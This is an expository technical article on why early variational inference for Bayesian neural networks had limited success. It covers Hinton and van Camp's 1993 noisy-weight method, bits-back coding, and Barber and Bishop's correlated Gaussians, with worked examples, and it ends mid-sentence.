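# Why early variational inference for Bayesian neural networks had limited success

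## What is a posterior over network weights, and how does variational inference approximate it?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and ordinary training finds one value for each. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, which lets it express how much uncertainty the training data leave. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference approximates it by using optimisation to find the closest member of a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians. Researchers have tried this on neural networks since 1993, and the early attempts have a poor reputation. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) wrote in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that variational inference "has been applied to these models, but with limited success".

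In 1993, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* gave each weight an independent Gaussian. In 1998, Barber and Bishop's *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks* used a Gaussian that allowed correlations between weights. In 2011, Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* introduced a method that worked with most kinds of network, whereas the earlier methods worked with only a few simple designs.

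The remark comes from a survey of related work, without supporting numbers, and Gal and Ghahramani had a competing method to propose. It is unclear whether they meant limited compared with an ordinary network, another approximation, or the exact posterior if someone could compute it. The cause is also unclear. The Gaussians may have been too crude, or the optimiser may have failed to find the best Gaussian available. The exact posterior might also have predicted no better, in which case the fault would be in the model rather than the approximation.

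### A network as a probabilistic model

Barber and Bishop worked with a network that has one layer of hidden units. For an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x).$$

Each of the $H$ hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $u_i$, and passes it through an S-shaped function $\sigma$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, with weights $v_i$. The vector $w$ contains all the weights.

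To make this a probabilistic model, we assume that each observed target $t$ equals $f(x,w)$ plus Gaussian noise. The probability of the training data $D$ given $w$ is then the likelihood $p(D\mid w)$. Its negative logarithm is the sum of squared errors on the training set, up to a scale factor and an additive constant, so ordinary least-squares training looks for the weights with the highest likelihood.

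The prior $p(w)$ describes the weights before any data arrive. It is usually a broad Gaussian centred on zero, because at that stage there is little reason to favour one setting over another. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Conventional training amounts to finding the single most probable weight vector under the posterior, which is the one that minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights ("weight decay"). Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, treats conventional training as an approximation to the Bayesian answer that is reasonable when the posterior has one sharp peak.

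A full Bayesian forecast uses every weight vector. The predictive distribution for a new input is

$$p(t\mid x,D)=\int p(t\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw,$$

an average over all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) likens this to an ensemble of uncountably many networks. Where training data are plentiful the probable networks agree and the forecast is narrow. Far from the data they disagree, and the forecast ought to widen.

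The integral has no closed form, and computing it by brute force is infeasible. A network with 13 inputs, a bias input and four hidden units has only 60 weights, yet a grid with ten values per weight would need $10^{60}$ evaluations. Drawing weights at random from the prior works little better because, as Barber and Bishop point out, the posterior is vanishingly small except in narrow regions, and nobody knows in advance where those are. Modern networks are much larger, and the same obstacle remains. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still starts from the premise that exact inference is infeasible.

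### The variational free energy

Variational inference picks a distribution $q(w)$ from a family that is easy to work with and makes it as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\,dw,$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Taken in this order, it grows very large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but stays modest if $q$ misses a region where the posterior has plenty. A $q$ with this objective therefore tends to settle inside one region of good weights rather than stretch across several.

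At first sight this gets nowhere, because the formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule isolates the awkward part:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\log p(D)+\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The term $\log p(D)$ is unknown but does not depend on $q$, so an optimiser can ignore it. What remains is the variational free energy:

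$$F(q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big]}_{\text{error cost}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{complexity cost}}.$$

The error cost is the expected misfit to the training data when the weights are drawn from $q$. The complexity cost is the distance between $q$ and the prior, which Hinton and van Camp interpret as the amount of information needed to describe the weights to someone else. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, $-F$ never exceeds $\log p(D)$, the log of the "evidence". Current texts such as Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, therefore call $-F$ the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

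The error cost is a sum over training examples, whereas the complexity cost is counted once regardless of the number of examples, so the complexity cost can dominate when there are many weights and few data. Training can also converge to a bad approximation, and because $\log p(D)$ is unknown, we cannot tell from the final value of $F$ how far $q$ is from the posterior.

For Gaussians the complexity cost has a closed form. If one weight has the approximate posterior $N(\mu_q,\sigma_q^2)$ and the prior $N(\mu_p,\sigma_p^2)$, where the second entry is the variance, then

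$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q}+\frac{\sigma_q^2-\sigma_p^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The penalty for each weight rises as its mean moves away from the prior mean, and grows without limit as its variance shrinks towards zero.

A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent. If the prior does too, the complexity term is the sum of this expression over the weights. Each weight needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters. A full-covariance Gaussian also stores the covariance of each pair of weights, so $k$ weights require $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances in addition to the means. For 1,000 weights, that is 500,500 numbers, compared with 1,000 variances for the mean-field Gaussian.

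### One weight, four observations

The posterior can be computed exactly for a model with a single weight $w$ and no inputs, in which each observation equals $w$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior is $N(0,1)$, and four observations average 1. For Gaussians, precisions (one over the variance) add, so the prior contributes 1 and the data 4, for a total of 5. The exact posterior is therefore $N(0.8,\,0.2)$, with mean $4\times 1/5=0.8$ and variance $1/5=0.2$.

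Now let variational inference find it. With $q=N(m,s^2)$, and leaving out constants that do not depend on $q$, the error cost is $2(1-m)^2+2s^2$ and the complexity cost is $\tfrac12(s^2+m^2-1-\log s^2)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $-4(1-m)+m=0$, so $m=0.8$. Doing the same for $s^2$ gives $2+\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2s^2}=0$, so $s^2=0.2$. The optimum is the exact posterior, and some other choices of $q$ show what it trades off:

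| Choice of $q$ | Error cost | Complexity cost | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, $N(0,\,1)$ | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| A narrow fit to the data, $N(1,\,0.01)$ | 0.02 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| The exact posterior, $N(0.8,\,0.2)$ | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 |

The predictive distribution for a fifth observation is $N(0.8,\,1.2)$. Its variance is the sum of 1 from noise and 0.2 from uncertainty about the weight. A conventionally trained model has a single value for $w$, so it would leave out the 0.2.

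All of this depends on the output being linear in the weight, which makes the log-posterior quadratic and the posterior Gaussian. With S-shaped hidden units, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so no member of the family matches it and some divergence remains however good the optimiser is. The error term also becomes hard to evaluate. Hinton and van Camp could compute it exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear output units, and even then they used a lookup table.

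The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units and all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, as does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit whose response is symmetric about zero. With four such hidden units, each solution therefore has $4!\times 2^4=384$ equivalent copies. A Gaussian that covers only one copy loses nothing, since all 384 make identical predictions. The approximation does lose accuracy when it misses solutions that compute different functions, or when it misrepresents the shape of the posterior around any one solution. For example, if a hidden unit operates in the nearly straight part of its response, doubling its outgoing weight and halving its incoming weights barely changes the output. The posterior then has a long curved ridge along which those weights compensate for each other. A full-covariance Gaussian can tilt to align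 with the ridge but cannot bend along its curve, and a mean-field Gaussian can do neither.

### The rivals of the 1990s

The Laplace approximation also produces a Gaussian, but with less computation. Bishop describes training the network in the ordinary way to find a most probable weight vector, then computing the matrix $A$ of second derivatives of the training objective at that point. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred there with covariance $A^{-1}$, so it is wider in directions where the objective is flatter. If the network's output is also close to linear in the weights over the width of this Gaussian, the variance of a prediction is the noise variance plus $g^{\top}A^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. On a toy problem with 30 points from a noisy sine curve, the resulting error bars widened where data were scarce, as they should.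 The method has some theoretical support, since under general conditions a posterior tends to a Gaussian as data accumulate. Its weakness is that it relies on the curvature at a single point. Barber and Bishop illustrated this on a regression problem with two parameters, where the Laplace fit had a KL divergence of 41 from the true posterior, against 4.6 for the best mean-field Gaussian and 3.9 for the best full-covariance one. They chose the example themselves, but it illustrates the case for variational inference, which is that a Gaussian fitted to the whole posterior can be far closer to it than one built from the peak alone.

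Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of weights from the posterior itself instead of approximating it with a Gaussian. Physicists devised it in 1987 for simulations of quantum chromodynamics, under the name "hybrid Monte Carlo", and its first statistical application was Radford Neal's work on neural networks. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over an uneven surface. The puck's position is the weight vector, and the height of the surface is minus the log of the posterior probability, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each step gives the puck a random push, follows its path for many small time increments using the gradient, and takes the end point as a candidate. In a perfect simulation the total energy would stay constant. In practice it drifts slightly, and the method accepts a candidate whose energy has risen by $\Delta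 H$ with probability $e^{-\Delta H}$, which exactly cancels the bias. Long paths let the sampler travel far in one step, whereas a plain random walk would keep leaving the narrow regions of high probability. Given enough computation, averaging the predictions of the sampled networks approximates the true predictive distribution "arbitrarily closely", as Neal puts it in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*. The computation required can be large. For a network with 16 hidden units and 200 training cases, Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, needed 500,000 gradient evaluations over the full training set and about four hours of computing. There is also no reliable test of whether a run has gone on long enough. HMC has nonetheless become the usual stand-in for the exact posterior, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses it as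 the "gold standard" for judging variational inference.

### Measuring accuracy and uncertainty

For regression, the simplest measure of accuracy is mean squared error, the squared difference between the mean of the predictive distribution and the true value, averaged over held-out test cases. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the true value. Neither measure depends on how confident the prediction was, so a method's uncertainty estimates could become much worse without changing either one.

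Test log-likelihood does take notice. It is the average log-probability (for continuous answers, log-density) that the predictive distribution gave to the held-out answers, and higher is better. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a true answer $y$ scores

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Suppose two forecasts both miss by 2. Their squared errors are equal, but the one with a standard deviation of 2 has a log-likelihood of $-2.1$, while the one with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of $-8.2$. If both had been exactly right, the more confident forecast would have scored better, with $-0.2$ against $-1.6$. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that on average no forecast scores better than the true distribution. But it combines accuracy and confidence in one number, so a low score may come from large errors,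 misplaced confidence, or a few test cases with both.

Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. To test a classifier, Valdenegro-Toro describes gathering all the predictions made with, say, 80% confidence and checking whether about 80% of them are correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. The equivalent test for regression is whether 90% intervals contain the true answer about 90% of the time. Well-calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful. For example, a weather service that announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated. Calibration should therefore be reported alongside a measure of accuracy.

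## What did Hinton and van Camp achieve in 1993?

Hinton and van Camp wanted to prevent overfitting, not to produce calibrated uncertainty. They assumed that a network generalises well when its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs in the training set. Researchers could already limit that information by removing connections, forcing groups of weights to share one value, or rounding each weight to a coarse grid. Rounding makes the bits easy to count, but the count changes in jumps, which makes it poorly suited to gradient-based training. Hinton and van Camp instead added Gaussian noise to each weight and learned the amount of noise during training. A noisy weight carries less information than a precise one, and the noise level can change smoothly.

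### A message to someone who has only the inputs

Hinton and van Camp counted the information using the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and its errors. In their setup, a sender has the inputs and correct outputs of every training case, while a receiver has only the inputs. The sender trains a network of an agreed design, then transmits its weights and its error on each case. The receiver runs the network and adds the errors back to get the exact outputs. Fitting the data more closely reduces the number of bits needed to send the errors but usually increases the number needed to send the weights.

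If sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution in advance, a value with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. With fixed zero-mean Gaussians for both the errors and the weights, minimising the message length amounts to least-squares training with weight decay. On this view, the weakness of weight decay is that it assumes every weight is sent at the same very fine precision. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights can be quite imprecise without much effect on the predictions.

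### Getting the bits back

The "bits back" argument shows that noisy weights take few bits to communicate, even though the sender now has to communicate a mean and a variance for each weight. The sender and receiver agree on a prior $P$ for a weight, and training gives the sender an approximate posterior $Q$.

1. The sender draws a precise value $w$ from $Q$, to within a tiny tolerance $t$, using a string of random bits to make the choice. This uses up $-\log t-\log Q(w)$ of them.
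2. The sender transmits $w$ in a code based on $P$, at a cost of $-\log t-\log P(w)$, followed by the errors that the network makes with the drawn weights.
3. The receiver decodes the weights and the errors, and so recovers the correct outputs.
4. The receiver now has the full training set, and runs the same learning algorithm as the sender to obtain the same $Q$.
5. Knowing both $Q$ and $w$, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

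Those bits could have been something useful, such as another compressed file. The sender has delivered them along with the training outputs, so they don't count towards the cost of the network. The average net cost of the weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[(-\log t-\log P(w))-(-\log t-\log Q(w))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

which is the complexity cost in the variational free energy.

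For the single weight in the earlier example, with prior $N(0,1)$ and posterior $N(0.8,0.2)$, sending the drawn value at a tolerance of 0.001 takes 11.90 bits on average. The receiver recovers 10.85 of them, for a net length of 1.05 bits (0.72 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give). A tolerance a thousand times finer adds about 10 bits to both the sent and recovered amounts, so the net length is unchanged. Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, give a simpler case. If two codes for the same item are equally short, the sender can use the next bit of an unrelated message to choose between them, which conveys that bit without adding any length.

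In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, Honkela and Valpola (2004) explain that the expected message length equals the variational free energy up to a constant, so shortening the message is the same problem as fitting an approximate Bayesian posterior. They credit the coding scheme to Chris Wallace in 1990 and its name to Hinton and van Camp, while course notes from Monash University (2005) date the scheme to a paper Wallace published in 1986.

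The scheme has limits as a method of real compression. *Minimal Random Code Learning (2018)* points out that the sender achieves the net message length only by transmitting the training outputs as well as the weights, and that it is unclear whether anyone can achieve it for the weights alone. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression (2017)* adds that the scheme is often impractical. These limits don't affect its use as a training objective, since nobody has to send the message. Blier and Ollivier reported a more awkward result in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). Their best variational code needed 89.0 kilobits for the training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while a code that simply retrained the network as labels arrived needed 45.3.

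### Computing the expected error without sampling

Hinton and van Camp found a way to compute the error cost exactly for squared error, without drawing any samples during training.

For a given input vector $x$, hidden unit $h$ receives a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are independent Gaussians, so the sum is Gaussian too, with mean $\sum_j \mu_{jh}x_j$ and variance $\sum_j \sigma_{jh}^2x_j^2$, where $\mu_{jh}$ and $\sigma_{jh}^2$ are the mean and variance of the weight from input $j$. The S-shaped function makes the unit's output non-Gaussian, but the output's mean $a_h$ and variance $b_h$ depend only on the sum's mean and variance. Hinton and van Camp therefore computed $a_h$ and $b_h$ in advance for a grid of values of the sum's mean and variance, and stored the results in a table. A 300 by 300 table with linear interpolation was accurate enough. A second table held the derivatives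 that backpropagation needs.

The output unit is linear, so its mean and variance follow by simple algebra. If the outgoing weight of unit $h$ has mean $\mu_h$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$, then, leaving aside the output bias,

$$\bar y=\sum_h a_h\mu_h,\qquad V=\sum_h\big(\mu_h^2b_h+a_h^2\sigma_h^2+b_h\sigma_h^2\big),$$

and the expected squared error for a target $d$ is $(d-\bar y)^2+V$. Suppose there is one hidden unit, its output has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, and its outgoing weight has mean 2 and variance 0.1. The network's output then has mean 1 and variance $0.16+0.025+0.004=0.189$. For a target of 1.2, the expected squared error is $0.04+0.189=0.229$, and most of it comes from the noise. Training can lower that figure by making the weights more precise, for which it pays a higher complexity cost.

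The calculation fails with a second hidden layer. A unit in that layer receives a sum of noisy weights multiplied by noisy, non-Gaussian outputs. Its total input is no longer Gaussian, so a mean and a variance are not enough to look up its response. Units in the second layer also share the same noisy inputs from the first, so their outputs are correlated and their variances no longer simply add up at the output unit. The output unit must also be linear, because a nonlinear one would again require more than a mean and a variance. Hinton and van Camp considered treating the network as approximately linear over the range of the noise, but that works only when the noise is small, and the method was meant to allow a lot of it.

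This obstacle persists. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues compute the whole output distribution of a noisy layer exactly, but only for a single layer whose hidden units are independent given the input. They also report that methods that pass means and variances through many layers accumulate error, and that one well-known method's predictions were badly distorted after five layers.

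### A prior that adapts to the weights

The description length of the weights depends on the prior, and a poorly chosen prior gives good weights a long description. Hinton and van Camp fitted the prior during training, along with the other parameters. They admitted that this is "a funny kind of prior", since a true prior cannot depend on the data, and they ignored the few extra bits needed to tell the receiver what it was.

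A single Gaussian prior still fits the weights of some networks poorly. Suppose half the weights are near 0 and half near 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the best single Gaussian prior, each weight takes 2.35 bits to encode. With a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one centred on each cluster, it takes about 1 bit, which specifies the weight's cluster. Hinton and van Camp took this kind of prior from earlier work by Steven Nowlan and Hinton, who had used it for weights without noise. During training, the Gaussians move towards clusters of weights, and the weights move towards the centres of the Gaussians.

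The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no convenient formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound. If $\pi_i$ is the proportion of component $i$ in the mixture and $G_i$ is the KL divergence from the weight's posterior to that component, the bound is

$$\hat G=-\log\sum_i \pi_i e^{-G_i}.$$

This is also a message length. The sender picks a component at random, favouring those that encode the weight in fewer bits, and sends that choice before the weight. The receiver later recovers the random bits used to choose the component and the weight.

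Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, objected that the approach depends on choosing a "good" prior in advance. The adaptive mixture partly addresses this objection because its means, widths and proportions are learned from the data. The user still has to choose the number of components and their starting values, which can affect the solution that training reaches.

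### The peptide experiment

The paper reports one experiment, under the heading "Preliminary Results". The task was to predict a single number, the effectiveness of a peptide molecule, from 128 measurements of the molecule. Hinton and van Camp trained on 105 molecules and tested on the other 420. They deliberately kept the training set small, since limiting the information in the weights should help most when data are scarce. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights including biases, about five for every training case. They used a mixture of five Gaussians as the prior for the weights.

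Hinton and van Camp trained the network five times from different random starting points, chose the run with the lowest total cost without using the test data, and reported that run's test result. They measured performance by relative error, which is the squared error on the test set divided by the squared error from always guessing the test set's mean, so a score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing the mean.

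| Model | Choice of penalty | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Network with noisy weights | Set by the description length | 0.286 |
| Network with weight decay | Tuned on part of the training set | 0.317 |
| Network with gradually increased weight decay | Tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients | Tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Network without noise or penalty | None | 0.967 |
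| Linear regression without penalty | None | 35.6 |

The gain over no regularisation is very large, and it shows that a network with far more weights than training cases can predict well if something limits the information in the weights. Weight decay achieved most of that gain, however. The fair comparison is with weight decay tuned on the training data, which the new method beat by about 10%. The new method also needed no validation set, an advantage with only 105 cases. It even did slightly better than the two models tuned on the test set, a practice Hinton and van Camp called "cheating".

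The differences at the top of the table are nonetheless small. If the prediction errors were roughly Gaussian, chance variation in the average of 420 squared errors would be about 7%, or 0.02 at this level. Some of that variation cancels when two methods are tested on the same cases, but a gap of 0.005 is still weak evidence of a real difference, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated splits. Linear regression also tied with the network trained with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp thought that small weights had kept the hidden units in the nearly straight part of their response, which would make the whole network effectively linear. If a linear model does this well, the dataset is a poor test of whether the method can learn a complicated function. The results also cover only squared error, so they don't show whether the network's uncertainty estimates were any good.

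Testing on one small dataset was normal at the time. Prechelt (1996), in *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, examined 190 journal articles from 1993 and 1994 and found that only 8% used more than one real-world problem. 78% of the articles failed his "very modest" standard, which required two realistic or real problems and a comparison with one existing algorithm. Hinton and van Camp made better comparisons than many of their contemporaries, and they wrote that "much more experimental work" was needed to tell whether the method was competitive.

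### Two warnings in the results

When Hinton and van Camp trained with the full complexity penalty from the start, the method failed. The optimiser quickly made all the weights equal and negative, used the output unit's bias to predict the training mean for every molecule, and then had great difficulty escaping this solution. The adaptive prior helps to explain why the optimiser favoured it. If all the weights have the same distribution, the prior can match it, which reduces the penalty almost to zero.

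To avoid the trap, Hinton and van Camp multiplied the complexity penalty by a coefficient that began at 0.05 and rose in twelve stages to 1, with 100 updates at each stage before the last. This let the network learn something from the data before the full penalty applied. The technique is still used, under the name "KL annealing", and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks (2025)* describes it as "particularly effective".

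The second warning is more serious. The solution that ignored its inputs had the lowest total description length of any that Hinton and van Camp found, despite a relative error of about 1.0. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing the weights. The network with a relative error of 0.286 was therefore a worse solution by the method's own measure, and they obtained it only because the gradual schedule steered the optimiser away from the solution that ignored its inputs.

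A useful network's weights could add only a little to the total description length. With the noise level fitted to the data, describing the errors takes $\tfrac{N}{2}\log(\text{mean squared error})$ nats plus a constant, where $N$ is the number of training cases. If the useful network's expected error on the training set, noise included, was the same as on the test set, going from a relative error of 1 to 0.286 would save $52.5\times\log(1/0.286)\approx 66$ nats. Spread over 521 weights, that is 0.13 nats each, or less than a fifth of a bit. A network whose weights took more than this on average to describe would have a longer total description length than one that ignored its inputs.

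The result does not show which part of the method was at fault. The useful network may have scored badly on the objective because independent Gaussians fitted its posterior badly. But training had also adapted the prior, so the data may have been more probable under the useless solution's prior, giving that solution a higher evidence $p(D)$. Later theory supports the first explanation in a simpler setting. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) prove that for linear networks with one hidden layer and a fixed prior, the best mean-field Gaussian has every weight mean at zero beyond a certain width.

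In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), Shaw, Cohan and colleagues revived bits-back coding and the adaptive mixture prior for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The task was to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A hand-built solution had a complexity of about 870 bits and was perfectly accurate on strings outside the training distribution. A network trained from a random start ended with a complexity of 2.8 million bits and 60% accuracy on those strings. The optimiser failed to find the good network even though it scored better on the objective, whereas in 1993 the bad network scored better.

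### Would training discourage correlated weights?

Hinton and van Camp knew that treating the weights as independent was a strong assumption. David MacKay, who had developed the Laplace approximation for networks, had told them that the covariances between weights were significant when he fitted a Gaussian around a solution found by ordinary training. They replied that this need not be true of their method, because ordinary training ignores correlations when it chooses a solution, whereas their method adjusts the Gaussian throughout training. If the data leave two weights strongly correlated, treating them as independent overstates the information in them. Training should therefore move toward solutions where the weights are close to independent.

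This pressure is easy to compute when the exact posterior over two weights is a Gaussian with correlation $\rho$. The best independent approximation then adds $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$ to the description length, which is 0.14 nats for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 nats for 0.9. Since a whole network could shorten the description of the peptide data by only some tens of nats, a few dozen strongly correlated pairs would matter. Hinton and Zemel made the same argument about networks with random hidden activities instead of random weights.

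However, this pressure can only reduce correlations without worsening the fit if some networks with weakly correlated weights also fit the data well. If every network that fits well has strongly correlated weights, training will lead to either a penalty for ignoring the correlations or a worse fit. Hinton and van Camp wrote that it was "not clear how much is lost" by ignoring the correlations, and that they were running simulations to find out whether the pressure was strong enough to suppress them. The paper contains no results from those simulations, and later work provided the evidence on how much is lost by assuming independence.

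## What did Barber and Bishop gain by modelling correlations between weights?

Hinton and van Camp hoped that training would find solutions whose weights were nearly independent. Barber and Bishop described the correlations between weights as "often very strong" and worked out how to fit a Gaussian that includes them, at least for small networks.

### Weights that compensate for each other

Weights become correlated because the data constrain only the network's output, and several weights contribute to it. Suppose two hidden units both output values close to 1 on every training input. The network's output is close to $w_1+w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the units' outgoing weights. If $w_1$ rises by 0.3 and $w_2$ falls by 0.3, the fit barely changes.

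Give each weight the prior $N(0,1)$ and take four observations that average 1, with noise variance 1, as in the earlier single-weight example. The posterior is exactly Gaussian, with a mean of 0.44 for each weight and a correlation of $-0.8$ between them. The best mean-field Gaussian has the same means but the wrong variances:

| Quantity | Variance in the exact posterior | Variance in the best mean-field Gaussian |
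|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Difference between the weights | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The observations give no information about the difference between the two weights, so its variance should stay at the prior value of 2. The mean-field Gaussian makes this variance five times too small and nearly doubles the variance of the sum. As a result, the error bars are too wide for a new input that resembles the training data. They are far too narrow for an input where one unit outputs 1 and the other $-1$, because the network's output is then the difference between the weights. Yet the KL divergence from this approximation to the posterior is only 0.51 nats, so the uncertainty can be badly wrong even when the divergence is small.

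In *Developments in Probabilistic Modelling with Neural Networks* (1995), MacKay reviewed the method, then called "ensemble learning". Barber and Bishop credit MacKay with a partial remedy, applying a linear transformation to the inputs before they reach the network. If two inputs nearly always rise together, their weights into a hidden unit can compensate for each other. Giving the network the sum and difference of those inputs removes most of this effect, and independent Gaussians over the new weights then amount to correlated Gaussians over the old ones. But transforming the inputs cannot remove the correlation between two outgoing weights like those in the example. According to Barber and Bishop, MacKay's proposal was never implemented.

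### Sixty dimensions reduced to one

Barber and Bishop kept the restrictions of the 1993 method: one hidden layer, a linear output and Gaussian noise. The difficult part of the objective is still the expected squared error on each training case, which expands to

$$\sum_{i,j}\big\langle v_iv_j\,\sigma(u_i\!\cdot x)\,\sigma(u_j\!\cdot x)\big\rangle-2t\sum_i\big\langle v_i\,\sigma(u_i\!\cdot x)\big\rangle+t^2,$$

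where angle brackets denote an average over the approximate posterior. If the weights are independent, the average for two different hidden units splits into a product of separate averages. Correlations prevent this, so Barber and Bishop had to deal with every pair of hidden units, in three steps.

1. They average over the outgoing weights exactly. For any fixed values of the incoming weights, the outgoing weights are still Gaussian and appear only in the product $v_iv_j$. This step leaves a quadratic expression in the incoming weights.
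2. They replace the incoming weights with the total inputs to the two units, $a_i=u_i\cdot x$ and $a_j=u_j\cdot x$. The S-shaped functions depend on nothing else, and both totals are Gaussian, so an integral over dozens of weights becomes an integral over two numbers. Differentiating this simpler integral with respect to the covariance recovers the quadratic expression from the first step.
3. They eliminate one of the two numbers by choosing $\sigma$ to be the error function, $\sigma(a)=\sqrt{2/\pi}\int_0^a e^{-s^2/2}\,ds$, which has nearly the same shape as the usual logistic function when suitably scaled. Its average over a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ is another error function, $\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{1+s^2}\big)$.

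If the two total inputs have means $m_i$ and $m_j$, standard deviations $s_i$ and $s_j$, and correlation $\rho$, the remaining integral is

$$\big\langle\sigma(a_i)\sigma(a_j)\big\rangle=\int N(z;0,1)\;\sigma(m_i+s_iz)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_j+\rho s_jz}{\sqrt{1+s_j^2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)dz.$$

A computer can evaluate this integral accurately from the integrand's values at a few well-chosen points. Barber and Bishop also noted that a three-dimensional lookup table could replace this calculation, much like the two-dimensional tables Hinton and van Camp had used. No step involves random sampling, so the gradients contain no sampling noise and standard optimisers for smooth functions work.

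The error function also gives the mean prediction in closed form. If a hidden unit's total input has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.52, whereas fixing the weights at their means would give 0.68.

The number of integrals grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Four units form ten distinct pairs, counting each unit paired with itself, so 128 training cases need 1,280 integrals each time the optimiser evaluates the error cost. With 100 units and 10,000 cases, the number is about 50 million. Neither this method nor the 1993 one works with a second hidden layer.

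### A cheaper covariance matrix

Because a full covariance matrix for $k$ weights has so many entries, Barber and Bishop also implemented a restricted form,

$$C=\mathrm{diag}(d_1^2,\ldots,d_k^2)+\sum_{i=1}^{s}\mathbf{s}_i\mathbf{s}_i^{\top},$$

which combines a separate variance for each weight with $s$ vectors. Each vector describes one way in which the weights vary together. The number of stored values is $k(s+1)$, which grows only in proportion to the number of weights:

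| Network | Weights | Entries in a full covariance | Diagonal plus one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and Bishop, house prices | 60 | 1,830 | 120 |
| Hinton and van Camp, peptides | 521 | 135,981 | 1,042 |
| Graves, speech | 139,536 | 9,735,217,416 | 279,072 |

At four bytes per number, the full covariance matrix for Graves's speech network would take 39 gigabytes. The restricted form would take about one megabyte, so storage alone does not explain why researchers modelled no correlations between weights in larger networks.

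In the two-weight example, a single vector with entries 0.67 and $-0.67$, plus a separate variance of 0.11 for each weight, reproduces the exact covariance. With three interchangeable units, each pair of outgoing weights must be negatively correlated, and one vector cannot make every pair move in opposite directions. In general, $n$ such units need $n-1$ vectors. Barber and Bishop recommended making $s$ as large as computing time allowed, since a more flexible Gaussian can fit the posterior at least as closely.

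### Learning the prior and the noise level

The method also estimates the precision of the prior, $\alpha$, and the precision of the noise, $\beta$. Hinton and van Camp had fitted single values for the parameters of their prior. Barber and Bishop gave $\alpha$ and $\beta$ broad prior distributions of their own and approximated their posteriors along with that of the weights, treating the three as independent of one another. Training alternates between fitting the Gaussian over the weights and updating the average values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If we leave out the small contributions from the broad priors, the updates are

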